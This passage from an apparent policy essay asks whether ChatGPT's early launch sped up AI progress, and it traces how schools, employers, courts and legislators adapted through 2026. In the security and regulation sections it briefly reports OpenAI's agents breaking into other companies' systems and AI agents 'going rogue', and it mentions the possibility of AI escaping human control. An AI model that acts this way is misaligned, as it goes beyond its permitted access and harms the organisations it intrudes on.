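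Epoch AI also combines many tests of what models can do into a single score. Its *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. METR, which tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks they can complete. Its results show a smaller acceleration, of 40%, starting in October 2024.

These changes came well over a year after the launch. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* links them to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and to developers' greater use of reinforcement learning. ChatGPT's success may have helped pay for that research, but the timing fits just as well if researchers simply found a good method. Epoch AI warns that its scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, so there is little reliable data from before the launch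 for comparison. In November 2026, Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index (Epoch AI's *Our latest work*), so the figures may shift.

Experts' forecasts moved much more sharply. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers in 2022, before the launch, and again in the autumn of 2023. Katja Grace and colleagues reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). In the first survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2060. In the second, the date was 2047.

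Thirteen years is a big change in one year, but it's a change in what researchers believed. A researcher who found out in 2023 that chatbots were better than she had thought would bring her forecast forward even if the launch hadn't sped up research at all. GPT-4 also came out between the surveys, so ChatGPT may not account for the whole change. The answers also depended heavily on the wording. When researchers were asked in 2023 when machines would be able to do every human occupation, which is nearly the same question, their forecast was 2116.

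ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the boom in H100 chips all arrived within about a year, and nobody can observe what would have happened with the other two but without ChatGPT. The evidence is compatible with the launch having brought more powerful AI nearer by almost no time or by more than a year. It seems likely that the launch sped up progress at least a little, because it attracted money and rivals.

### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

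OpenAI studied this problem before releasing GPT-4. The *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI's account of the model's risks and safeguards, defined "acceleration risk" as the danger that a race among AI developers would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring AI timelines forward. OpenAI recruited forecasters who had done well in forecasting competitions. They predicted how changes to the launch, such as its timing, publicity and the way OpenAI sold the model, would affect concrete indicators of acceleration.

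The forecasters thought that delaying GPT-4 by a further six months would reduce acceleration, as would publicising it more quietly than GPT-3. OpenAI commented that recent launches had shown it the limits of quiet publicity, especially when a new capability is easy to use. It was presumably thinking of ChatGPT, which it had introduced as a modest research preview.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without waiting the extra six months, and the system card doesn't explain why. The company said acceleration risk was one reason it had already spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements. But it would have needed to test a new model anyway, so it's hard to tell how much of that time, if any, was meant to slow the race.

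There were decent reasons not to wait longer. Bing's chatbot already ran on an early version of GPT-4, and Claude came out on the same day as GPT-4, so a delay would have held back less than it might have a few months earlier. The forecasters may have taken this into account. OpenAI had asked for something close to an estimate of D but told the public only that D was greater than zero, so outsiders can't tell whether waiting six months would have delayed dangerous systems by a week or a year.

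The company also studied how GPT-4 might affect international stability and concluded that the most likely effect was more demand for competing products in other countries.

OpenAI mentioned no forecast of this kind when it launched ChatGPT, though that launch probably did far more to set off the race.

### Does hurrying leave less overhang?

The month before OpenAI released GPT-4, Altman suggested in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that reaching AGI sooner might be safer, partly because it would leave "less of a compute overhang". GPT-4's system card then listed "accelerated AI timelines" among the dangers of a race. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Sam Altman* noted that postponing GPT-4 to reduce acceleration didn't fit a strategy of short timelines. OpenAI could consistently have wanted short timelines without a race, but racing is the most obvious way to shorten them.

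The size of the jump after a long pause would depend on what companies do in the meantime. Suppose, for illustration, that a dollar buys twice as much computing every two years. After ten years, the same budget would train a model with 32 times the compute. Training compute has recently grown fivefold a year, a rate that reaches 32-fold in a little over two years. On these assumptions, a ten-year pause in both training and spending would lead to a jump equal to only about two years of ordinary growth.

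The jump would be much larger if companies kept building data centres throughout the pause, or if researchers kept improving their algorithms. So a pause that covered only large training runs could be dangerous in the way Altman feared. Slowing chip production as well might remedy this. One reader of *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* thought this would be easier than slowing software progress, because chips depend on a fragile supply chain that runs through several countries.

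Altman instead tried to raise money to make more AI chips. Another commenter in the *Sam Altman* thread asked why anyone who feared a compute overhang would do that. The most charitable answer is that an overhang consists of unused computing power, and OpenAI intends to use its chips as soon as it gets them. That would avoid sudden jumps in progress, but it wouldn't make progress slow, and Altman's argument requires a slow takeoff.

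The overhang was also probably not small in early 2023. Another commenter in the thread pointed out that developers still had room to use much more compute, so a very short timeline would mean building AGI long before they reached the limit. The largest training runs have in fact grown fivefold a year, or roughly 400-fold since Altman's post. If AGI had arrived in 2023, developers could have multiplied the computing power behind it hundreds of times within four years, making a slow takeoff unlikely.

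A reader of *Short timelines* used made-up numbers to describe the gamble of hurrying. In one world, takeoff is fast whatever companies do and alignment is hard, so hurrying cuts humanity's chance of survival from 1% to 0%. In the other, overhangs matter a lot, and hurrying raises the chance from 5% to 50%. If the two worlds are equally likely, hurrying raises the overall chance from 3% to 25%. The whole gain depends on hurrying helping in the second world, and the growth in compute since 2023 is a reason to doubt that it does. If hurrying lowers the chance of survival there too, it is a mistake.

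The overhang argument works better for ChatGPT if it's about unreleased models instead of unused chips. In late 2022 several companies had chatbots that most people had never heard of, and NDTV reports that Amodei called his decision to hold back Claude a "one-time overhang". Releasing ChatGPT narrowed the gap between what the laboratories had and what the public had seen, but didn't close it, because OpenAI had been preparing GPT-4 for release since August. This was a real benefit, but it's the same benefit as the public's earlier start, which G already includes, so OpenAI can't count it twice.

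## Have people, schools and workplaces adapted in time?

Premise 4 is that society uses the time that early release gives it to adapt. People have used ChatGPT, but they can use AI without being ready for its effects. For example, a school hasn't adapted if its pupils all write their essays with a chatbot and its teachers still grade those essays as the pupils' own work.

### What counts as adapting

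*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability without changing what AI can do or who has it. Making ChatGPT itself safer therefore doesn't count, because that changes the AI rather than society.

"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" sorts measures by when they take effect. Avoidance makes a harmful use harder or more costly, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage once it has succeeded. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick employees into giving away passwords. The company can hide its staff's contact details (avoidance), train them to recognise such emails (defence), and plant false documents on its servers to make what the criminal steals less useful (remedy). In a school, a supervised exam is avoidance, a teacher questioning pupils about their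 essays is defence, and extra lessons for those who learned nothing are a remedy.

Adaptation takes time. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, calls the time available the adaptation buffer. It runs from a capability's first appearance at the frontier to its wide availability, giving people time to build defences. The buffer exists because the first model with a new ability is very expensive, but matching it soon gets cheaper. Toner says it's often only a couple of years before something that once needed a world-class computing cluster will run on a good gaming chip. Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide release, and better forecasts would let defenders start sooner.

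ChatGPT's launch gave schools almost no time to prepare, because teachers and pupils got free access to a tool that could write essays on the same day. The argument that early release helps society adapt therefore has to be that practising on a weak system makes society readier for strong ones. But the time to prepare for later systems may be short too, because open-weight models now closely follow the best closed ones. Most of these open-weight models won't run on a gaming chip, but a well-funded criminal can rent a more powerful computer.

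### Schools

New York City, the largest school district in the United States, blocked ChatGPT on school networks and devices in January 2023 and lifted the ban on 18 May, according to Bloomberg Law's *NYC Public Schools Allow ChatGPT Use After ‘Knee-Jerk’ Ban* (2023). Los Angeles and other large districts had also blocked the site, Education Week (2023) reported. In *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard*, the New York schools chancellor, Banks, wrote that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked what the technology could do for pupils and teachers. He added that schools could request access even during the ban.

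The ban was weak, since pupils could still use ChatGPT at home. The district reversed it within months, which was quick for a large bureaucracy, but that left it without a plan. *180 Degree Turn* (Klein, 2023) reports that New York announced an AI Policy Lab in October 2023 to guide its approach. GPT-4 had been out for nearly seven months by then.

Many teachers hoped that software could identify essays written by a chatbot. OpenAI released a detector in January 2023 but withdrew it that July because it was too inaccurate. By the company's own figures, it caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. If a chatbot wrote 20 of 100 essays, such a detector would catch about five of them and wrongly flag about seven of the 80 written by pupils. Liang and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, tested seven other detectors on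 91 essays by people who had learned English as a foreign language. On average, the detectors labelled more than half of the essays as AI-written. OpenAI's earlier GPT-2 detector had also fallen short of what the company thought necessary, so schools had some warning.

Many students still feel suspected of cheating with AI, even after OpenAI withdrew its tool for detecting AI-written text. In a December 2025 survey by RAND, a research organisation, 86% of college students believed their teachers were checking for AI, according to *Students Think AI Hurts Their Thinking. They Use It Anyway* (2026). Education Week (2026) reports that 64% of high school students worried about being accused of using AI to cheat.

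Meanwhile, students kept adopting AI. *More Students Use AI for Homework* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026) reports the results of a RAND survey, which CSBA summarises in *Students express mixed feelings on AI use for homework*. The share of students using AI for homework rose from 48% in May 2025 to 62% that December. Over much the same period, the share who thought it harmed critical thinking rose from 54% to 67%. These students use AI despite seeing a danger in it, perhaps because their classmates use it.

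Students have adopted AI faster than schools have told them what is allowed. *Only 6% of teachers say their school's AI policy is clear* (Constantin, 2026) draws on Stanford's AI Index, which found that four in five American high school and college students used AI for schoolwork but only half of middle and high schools had a policy on it. Forty-seven percent of students had wanted to use AI for a task but didn't know whether they were allowed to. A school can fix this with one clear page of rules, but most still hadn't written one more than three years after ChatGPT's launch.

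Training for teachers has improved more. The EdWeek Research Center asked American teachers three times how much AI training they had received, and Heubeck (2026), in *More Schools Are Providing AI Training for Teachers. Is It Any Good?*, reports the answers:

| Survey | Teachers with no AI training |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | almost 60% |
| Autumn 2025 | 50% |
| February and March 2026 | 42% |

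The share of teachers with training rose by roughly one percentage point a month, which is real progress. At that pace, the last teachers would get their first training around spring 2029, though they may take longer, since 13% of teachers said they weren't at all eager to learn. Only 9% were getting ongoing training. Much of it covers how to save time on lesson plans and emails, according to Jessica Garner, who works for a professional development organisation. She wants more training on how to teach and assess pupils who have AI.

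The largest training scheme started late. The American Federation of Teachers, a union, set up an academy with several AI developers to train 400,000 teachers, roughly a tenth of the US total. It held its first session on 18 March 2026 (Vilcarino, 2026, *Educators Feel Confident They Can Teach About AI. What Do Parents Think?*). By then, American students who had started high school in September 2022, before ChatGPT was released, were about to graduate.

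Pupils in poor districts have had less help with AI. In autumn 2024, 67% of low-poverty districts trained teachers on AI, compared with 39% of high-poverty ones, according to K-12 Dive's report on another RAND survey. *Higher-Income Parents Use AI More* (Diliberti, 2026) also found that better-off parents use AI more and encourage their teenagers to use it more. It isn't clear that this encouragement helps the teenagers, given what students say about critical thinking.

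The hardest change for schools is in how they assess what pupils have learned, since homework alone may mislead teachers. In a study of more than 26,000 Chinese high school students, AI raised homework scores but lowered exam results (Rogelberg, 2026, *Study finds AI boosted homework scores 18%—then tanked exam results 20%*).

One response is to go back to supervised writing. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that sales of blue books, the paper booklets American students use for handwritten exams, had risen 80% in two years at the University of California, Berkeley, and nearly 50% in a year at the University of Florida. Berkeley's law school now bars AI for most coursework. Handwritten exams are a cheap and effective way to avoid AI, but they test what a student can do in two hours without a computer. That makes them a poor substitute for a long research essay, and most jobs aren't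 much like that either.

Morning Consult's *AI Readiness in U.S. Schools* (2026), a survey commissioned by IBM, found that only 16% of parents thought schools were adapting well to AI, while 83% of educators felt prepared to teach pupils about it. Some of the educators' confidence is probably misplaced, since many teachers had received no training a few months earlier.

### Work

Some workplaces have adopted AI even faster than schools. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a 2026 survey in which 96% of summer associates, the law students whom firms employ over the summer, used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Teachers have been slower to use it in their own jobs. Gallup found that 59% of school staff used AI tools in the past year, and *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most* (Brenan, 2026) reports that 64% of those who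 did said it freed up time for the most important parts of the job. *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (GovTech, 2026) cites a Center for Democracy & Technology survey that put teachers' use at 85% in the 2024–25 school year, so estimates depend heavily on the survey. Teachers' use may also have stopped rising, since *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (Langreo, 2026) reports that it held steady over the past year.

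Surveys like these don't measure whether employers have changed how they train beginners or check their work. The effect on beginners matters most, because if firms give a chatbot the simple tasks beginners used to learn from, they save money now but may be short of experienced people in ten years.

There is some evidence that AI has started to reduce employment among young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. It found that in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work since late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The study controlled for shocks that hit a whole firm at once, which weakens the alternative explanation that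 technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic.

But *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found no significant effect on earnings or hours among 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations. Chatbots saved users about 3% of their working time on average. The two results can both be true, because an average over all ages could hide losses among the young, and Danish employers may behave differently from American ones. Both studies also measured the effects of models much weaker than today's.

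*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) found that about 5,000 customer support agents resolved 14% more problems an hour when their company gave them an AI assistant. The least experienced agents improved by 34%, while the most experienced hardly improved. An employer could use a tool like that to bring beginners up to standard faster or to hire fewer of them, but only the first would count as adapting in a way that helps beginners.

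A few workers have won formal protection. Hollywood's screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023, and their contract stopped studios from treating AI as a writer or forcing writers to use it. They won these terms quickly, within ten months of ChatGPT's launch. But the union represented only about 11,500 writers, and few occupations can shut down an industry. Other displaced workers have less protection. The main American programme for retraining people who lose their jobs to foreign trade was never meant for those displaced by software, and it stopped accepting new groups in July 2022.

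### Do people check the answers?

ChatGPT has carried a warning about false answers since its first day, so after four years of use people should have learned to check what it tells them. Court records are unusually good evidence of whether people check, because judges write decisions about lawyers who failed to.

In June 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan imposed a $5,000 penalty over a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. The case, *Mata v. Avianca*, was in newspapers around the world. Willison thought at the time that the story would inoculate lawyers against the same mistake, a hope he later called naive (Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*). Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about hallucinations, meaning false material that an AI has invented. Vaquill AI (2026), a legal software company, counted the American entries that involve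 lawyers:

| Year | US cases involving a lawyer |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to early October | 361 |

Even more of the American cases, 885, involve people who represented themselves. They have a better excuse, since many can't get a lawyer.

The worldwide numbers have recently started to fall. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Some of this drop may be due to cases that haven't been recorded yet. The database grew from about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), to 2,334 by 23 November 2026, an increase of 1,622. The quarterly figures for 2026 add up to only 1,390, so Charlotin has presumably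 also added some 230 cases from before 2026, and he'll probably find more from recent months too. A separate British count is still climbing. It stood at 76 confirmed or suspected cases in early September, according to *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (Lee, 2026), and reached 100 eight weeks later.

If the fall is real, it's striking given that lawyers' use of AI has risen over the same period. But Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools, which would mean that AI companies have made the product safer and lawyers aren't necessarily any more careful. That helps courts, and arguably supports the learning argument, but it isn't adaptation in Bernardi and colleagues' sense. Better tools could even make people check less, since someone who has found no errors in fifty answers won't look very hard at the next one.

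The errors that remain are also harder to spot. In February 2026 an American appeals court said that the problem now often appears as false quotations or misstatements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). Anyone can find out in a minute that a case doesn't exist, but somebody has to read a real case to find out that it doesn't support the argument. Specialised legal research tools also hallucinate, at rates of 17% to 33% in a 2025 study cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

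Courts have adapted reasonably well. They fine offenders, though the median fine in the American lawyer cases is only $3,000, and some judges have suspended lawyers from practice. The UNC Law Library also describes a new state court rule that requires filings to include a verification that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately. Opposing lawyers can also catch fake cases by looking up every citation, as they could long before ChatGPT. Punishment doesn't always work. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* reports that one lawyer in Alabama, after being caught, promised it wouldn't happen again and then did it again. Charlotin doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered, and a couple of thousand is tiny next to the number of documents that courts receive.

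But courts are probably better than most workplaces at catching AI's mistakes. A lawyer faces an opponent who is paid to find mistakes and a judge who can punish them, while an office worker who pastes a wrong figure into a report usually faces neither. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 48,000 people in 47 countries, found that 66% of employees who used AI had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% had made mistakes at work because of it. These figures are self-reported, so the real shares could be higher.

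### Finding and fixing software flaws

Computer security is closer to what Toner has in mind, because defenders can see a dangerous ability coming and prepare for it. AI that finds software flaws helps attackers break in, but it also helps owners fix the flaws first. Toner suggests building the best models' abilities into widely used defensive software before attackers get comparable models, and teaching the companies that run power grids and other critical infrastructure what to expect.

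The American government started early on part of this. In August 2023 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced a two-year contest to build AI systems that find and repair software flaws automatically. Bernardi and colleagues cite it as an example of acting in advance. In the final, in August 2025, the contestants' systems found 54 of the 70 flaws the organisers had planted in real open-source programs and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and wrote repairs for 11.

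Even in a contest designed to reward repairs, the systems found more flaws than they fixed. The gap is likely to be wider outside the contest, because a person has to check each repair, publish it and get users to install it, and volunteers maintain a lot of important software. Suppose AI tools report 1,000 real flaws a month and maintainers fix 200. After a year, 9,600 known flaws remain unfixed, and an attacker with a similar tool can find them. If better AI doubles the reports but maintainers still fix only 200 a month, the backlog more than doubles.

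A software repair only helps organisations that install it. In 2017 hackers stole the personal data of about 147 million people from the credit agency Equifax through a flaw that the company hadn't fixed, though a repair had been available for two months. Defence against AI-assisted hackers depends on thousands of organisations doing this kind of routine maintenance faster than they used to. Several companies were evidently not ready in 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into their systems.

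### Does slow adoption give society time?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and think society has more time to adapt than the pace of new models suggests. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products, each of which happens at its own speed. Factories needed decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's use to lag decades behind its abilities in fields where mistakes are dangerous, because hospitals and regulators won't allow faster adoption.

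If that's right, premise 4 is easier to defend, because institutions that adopt AI slowly can adapt to it as they go, whatever the laboratories are doing. But then OpenAI wouldn't need to release its systems early to give society time, since society would take that time anyway.

Slow adoption by organisations protects people only when those organisations control access to the technology. This protection seems plausible for hospitals, but not for homework. Pupils adopted ChatGPT on their own within months, and their schools were slow to respond. Similarly, summer associates and people representing themselves in court took up AI faster than courts could write rules about it. When anyone with a phone can use the technology, slow organisations are late to protect people from it. Average adoption hardly matters for hacking, since one capable group can do a lot of damage.

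In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens makes a different objection. She argues that Narayanan and Kapoor infer too much from gradual effects, because a change can arrive slowly and still be unlike any earlier one. Toner worries more about speed. She thinks making the most of adaptation buffers may not be enough if AI advances very fast and society has to deal with several new threats, along with economic and political turmoil, within a few years. She also doubts that the strategy would work against AI systems that escape human control, because humanity has no experience of adapting to anything like that.

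The two camps agree about more than one might expect. Toner thinks that trying to keep dangerous AI out of everyone's hands indefinitely would be both invasive and futile. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, written from the normal-technology side, stresses how much it cost to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though those depend on enriched uranium, which inspectors can track. Both would rather make society more resilient. They disagree mainly about how long society has to do it, and on that the record of the past four years is some help:

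| What happened | How long it took |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT to GPT-4 | under 4 months |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4o | 14 months |
| GPT-4o to GPT-5 | 15 months |
| ChatGPT's launch to New York's announcement of its AI Policy Lab | 10 months |
| *Mata v. Avianca* to the new rule on verifying citations | about 3 years |
| ChatGPT's launch to the first session of the teachers' academy | over 3 years |

If a school system takes three years to design a course and train teachers, the first lesson will come more than two model generations late. The system could keep up by teaching things that don't go out of date. A pupil who learned in 2023 to look up a chatbot's sources still has a useful habit, but a lesson on phrasing questions for GPT-3.5 would be worthless by now.

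ChatGPT's launch clearly prompted preparation. If pupils hadn't been using the technology, New York would hardly have set up an AI Policy Lab in 2023, and nobody would be training 400,000 teachers. So OpenAI was right that people respond more to AI they have encountered than to AI they have read about. But schools, employers and courts have mostly adjusted to chatbots that write text for a person to read, and often to versions that were already out of date. Checking citations is good preparation for a better chatbot, but it's much less useful against an AI agent that acts on its own, because the agent may have sent money or deleted files before a person checks its work.

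## Did governments use the time to make rules?

OpenAI's adaptation argument applied to governments as well as schools and offices. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, the company said a gradual transition would give policymakers time "to put regulation in place". Governments started making rules within months of ChatGPT's launch, but the main Western rules took about three years to bind anyone. The American executive order of 2023 lasted less than fifteen months, and in December 2026 the United States still had no federal law on the safety of frontier models.

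### Italy and China

Italy's data protection authority acted first. On 31 March 2023, four months after the launch, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI cut off users in Italy. The authority thought OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models, and it objected that nothing kept young children off the service. OpenAI restored access on 28 April after adding privacy notices, a way for people to object to the use of their data, and a question about age.

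Italy blocked ChatGPT under an existing law, the General Data Protection Regulation, which had applied across the EU since 2018. That let it act quickly, but it also kept the result modest. A privacy regulator can ask whether a company may use people's data, but it has no authority to ask whether the company's model could help someone build a weapon.

China wrote the first new national rules for chatbots. Its internet regulator published a draft in April 2023, and the final measures took effect on 15 August. Companies offering generative AI to the public had to use lawfully obtained training data and keep output in line with "core socialist values". They also had to pass a security assessment if the service could influence public opinion.

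ChatGPT probably sped up these measures, since Chinese companies were rushing to release rivals. But on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT's launch, China had already approved rules on "deep synthesis", which covers AI-generated text, voices and images. So it would probably have regulated chatbots anyway, though a bit later. China could also move quickly because a regulator issued the measures without needing a parliamentary vote.

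### The EU AI Act

The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT came out. The proposal sorted AI by what people use it for, so software that screens job applicants counted as high-risk. It had no specific rules for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can be used for many different tasks. EU governments were already discussing that gap in late 2021. They adopted a joint position that covered general-purpose AI on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's launch and too soon to be a response to it.

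The European Parliament's version of the AI Act, from June 2023, added separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, and Parliament named ChatGPT when it announced them. The EU would probably have regulated these models in some form without ChatGPT's launch, but the launch seems to have made the rules stricter and more specific.

Under the final Act, developers must document their general-purpose models, publish a summary of the training data, and have a copyright policy. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks, reduce them, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros).

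These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't fine anyone for breaking them until a year later, and models already on the market had until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing most of the duties on high-risk uses from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

### How late the rules were

| Rule | First bound developers | Time since ChatGPT's launch | Major OpenAI models released in between |
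|---|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI measures | 15 August 2023 | 8½ months | GPT-4 |
| EU duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 32 months | GPT-4, GPT-4o, o1, o3 |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 37 months | GPT-4, GPT-4o, o1, o3, GPT-5 |

A rule that came too late for GPT-4 isn't necessarily a failure. If the stakes in 2023 were as low as OpenAI thought, leaving GPT-4 unregulated did little harm. Premise 4 depends on whether rules arrive before the systems that need them. The EU did reasonably well by that standard, since its duties took effect five days before OpenAI released GPT-5 and about a year before OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems. But it would have done worse if AI had advanced faster, and ChatGPT's release didn't cause its early start, because the EU had proposed its law nineteen months before.

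### An American order and its repeal

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It required developers training a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, to tell the government and share the results of their safety tests. Two days later Britain opened an international summit at Bletchley Park, where the EU and 28 countries, including the US and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. Britain and the US each set up an AI safety institute to test such models.

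Some of this was under way before the launch. A 2020 law had required the American standards agency to write guidance on managing AI risks, which it published in January 2023. But it's hard to imagine a summit on frontier AI within a year of the launch if ChatGPT hadn't made the subject famous. GPT-4 and public warnings from AI researchers that spring also helped.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The institutes continued under new names, with the American one becoming the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They did much of the useful technical work that followed Bletchley. However, they tested models by agreement with the developers and had no power to stop a release.

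Trump then moved partway back towards Biden's approach. In June 2026 he asked developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, according to Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. In September he called the danger a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Two weeks later the White House announced another order and an accord with the industry. The vice president praised it as a way of working with companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

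The next step was a White House body set up in October, described in CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. By December, the force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

American developers therefore face more federal oversight than they did under Biden. But most of it rests on executive orders and agreements, which the next president could end as easily as Trump ended Biden's, so neither companies nor the people it is meant to protect can count on it lasting.

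### The states

California nearly acted much sooner. In August 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. Developers would have had to write safety protocols, be able to shut a model down, report incidents and hire outside auditors. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing that it focused on a model's size and not on how risky its use was.

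A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law from the same senator, Scott Wiener. Since January 2026, large frontier developers have had to publish their safety frameworks, report critical incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers, but they don't have to hire auditors. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. It takes effect in January 2027, 49 months after ChatGPT's launch.

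### The bills before Congress

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that became the FRONTIER Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The two representatives introduced the bill on 23 July. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would require independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers.

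*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills got through committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) gives some of the reasons. House Speaker Mike Johnson said of AI companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," and worried about losing America's edge over China. Other Republicans wanted the industry to take the lead. Some Democrats and safety advocates disliked the FRONTIER Act because it would override state laws on AI development for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from the same month that would have let the government block unsafe models but would also have overridden state laws.

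By December the bills were tougher. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act with two new bills, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and keep stronger state laws in place.

Anthropic had meanwhile been showing lawmakers its own, weaker draft bill, which Politico published in October. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) gives the bill's threshold for blocking a model, and Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) discusses the rest of the draft.

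| Proposal | Who would test models? | How could the government stop one? |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary could block its release |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | By refusing the approval that every advanced model would need |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | It could block dangerous models, but there would be no binding safety standards |
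| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who certify themselves | By persuading a court of an imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring over 50 people |

Under Anthropic's draft, the court would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model alone. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators, and state laws like SB 53 would lapse. Hashim concedes that the draft improves on FRONTIER in company security and automated AI research, but he thinks it might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company promised changes and admitted that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough".

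The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the four, and the only one that would let a regulator limit how fast a developer's models improve. But, as Hashim and colleagues note, most of it would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, its main duties would begin in July 2028, more than five and a half years after ChatGPT's launch. Even that is optimistic, because the act is a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks AI might be able to improve itself without human help in 2027, before those duties would begin.

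China doesn't have a comprehensive AI law either. Its cabinet put one on its legislative agenda in 2023. In November 2026, the country's economic planning agency was still promising to speed up AI legislation, the Chinese outlet ifeng reported.

The experience of using ChatGPT had little to do with these bills. Hashim attributes the change in Washington to a summer in which AI agents went rogue and employees of AI companies warned of disaster. That fits OpenAI's claim that people respond to what they have seen for themselves. But they saw advanced systems causing trouble, and under the adaptation argument, early release was supposed to spare them that by letting them prepare on weaker systems.

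### What OpenAI asked for, and what it opposed

OpenAI called for regulation early and repeatedly. *Planning for AGI and beyond* said developers should undergo independent audits before releasing new systems, and that major governments should have insight into large training runs. In May 2023, Altman told the US Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models. A week later, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* proposed an international authority, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, with power to audit developers and restrict deployment.

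The same post made an exception for models below a "significant capability threshold". OpenAI wanted these to be free of licences and audits because it thought the risks of existing systems were comparable to those of other internet technologies. *Time* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had pressed EU officials in September 2022, before ChatGPT existed, not to treat general-purpose models like GPT-3 as high-risk in themselves. The exception makes this lobbying less hypocritical than it first looks. In May 2023 Altman also said OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act, but he took this back within days.

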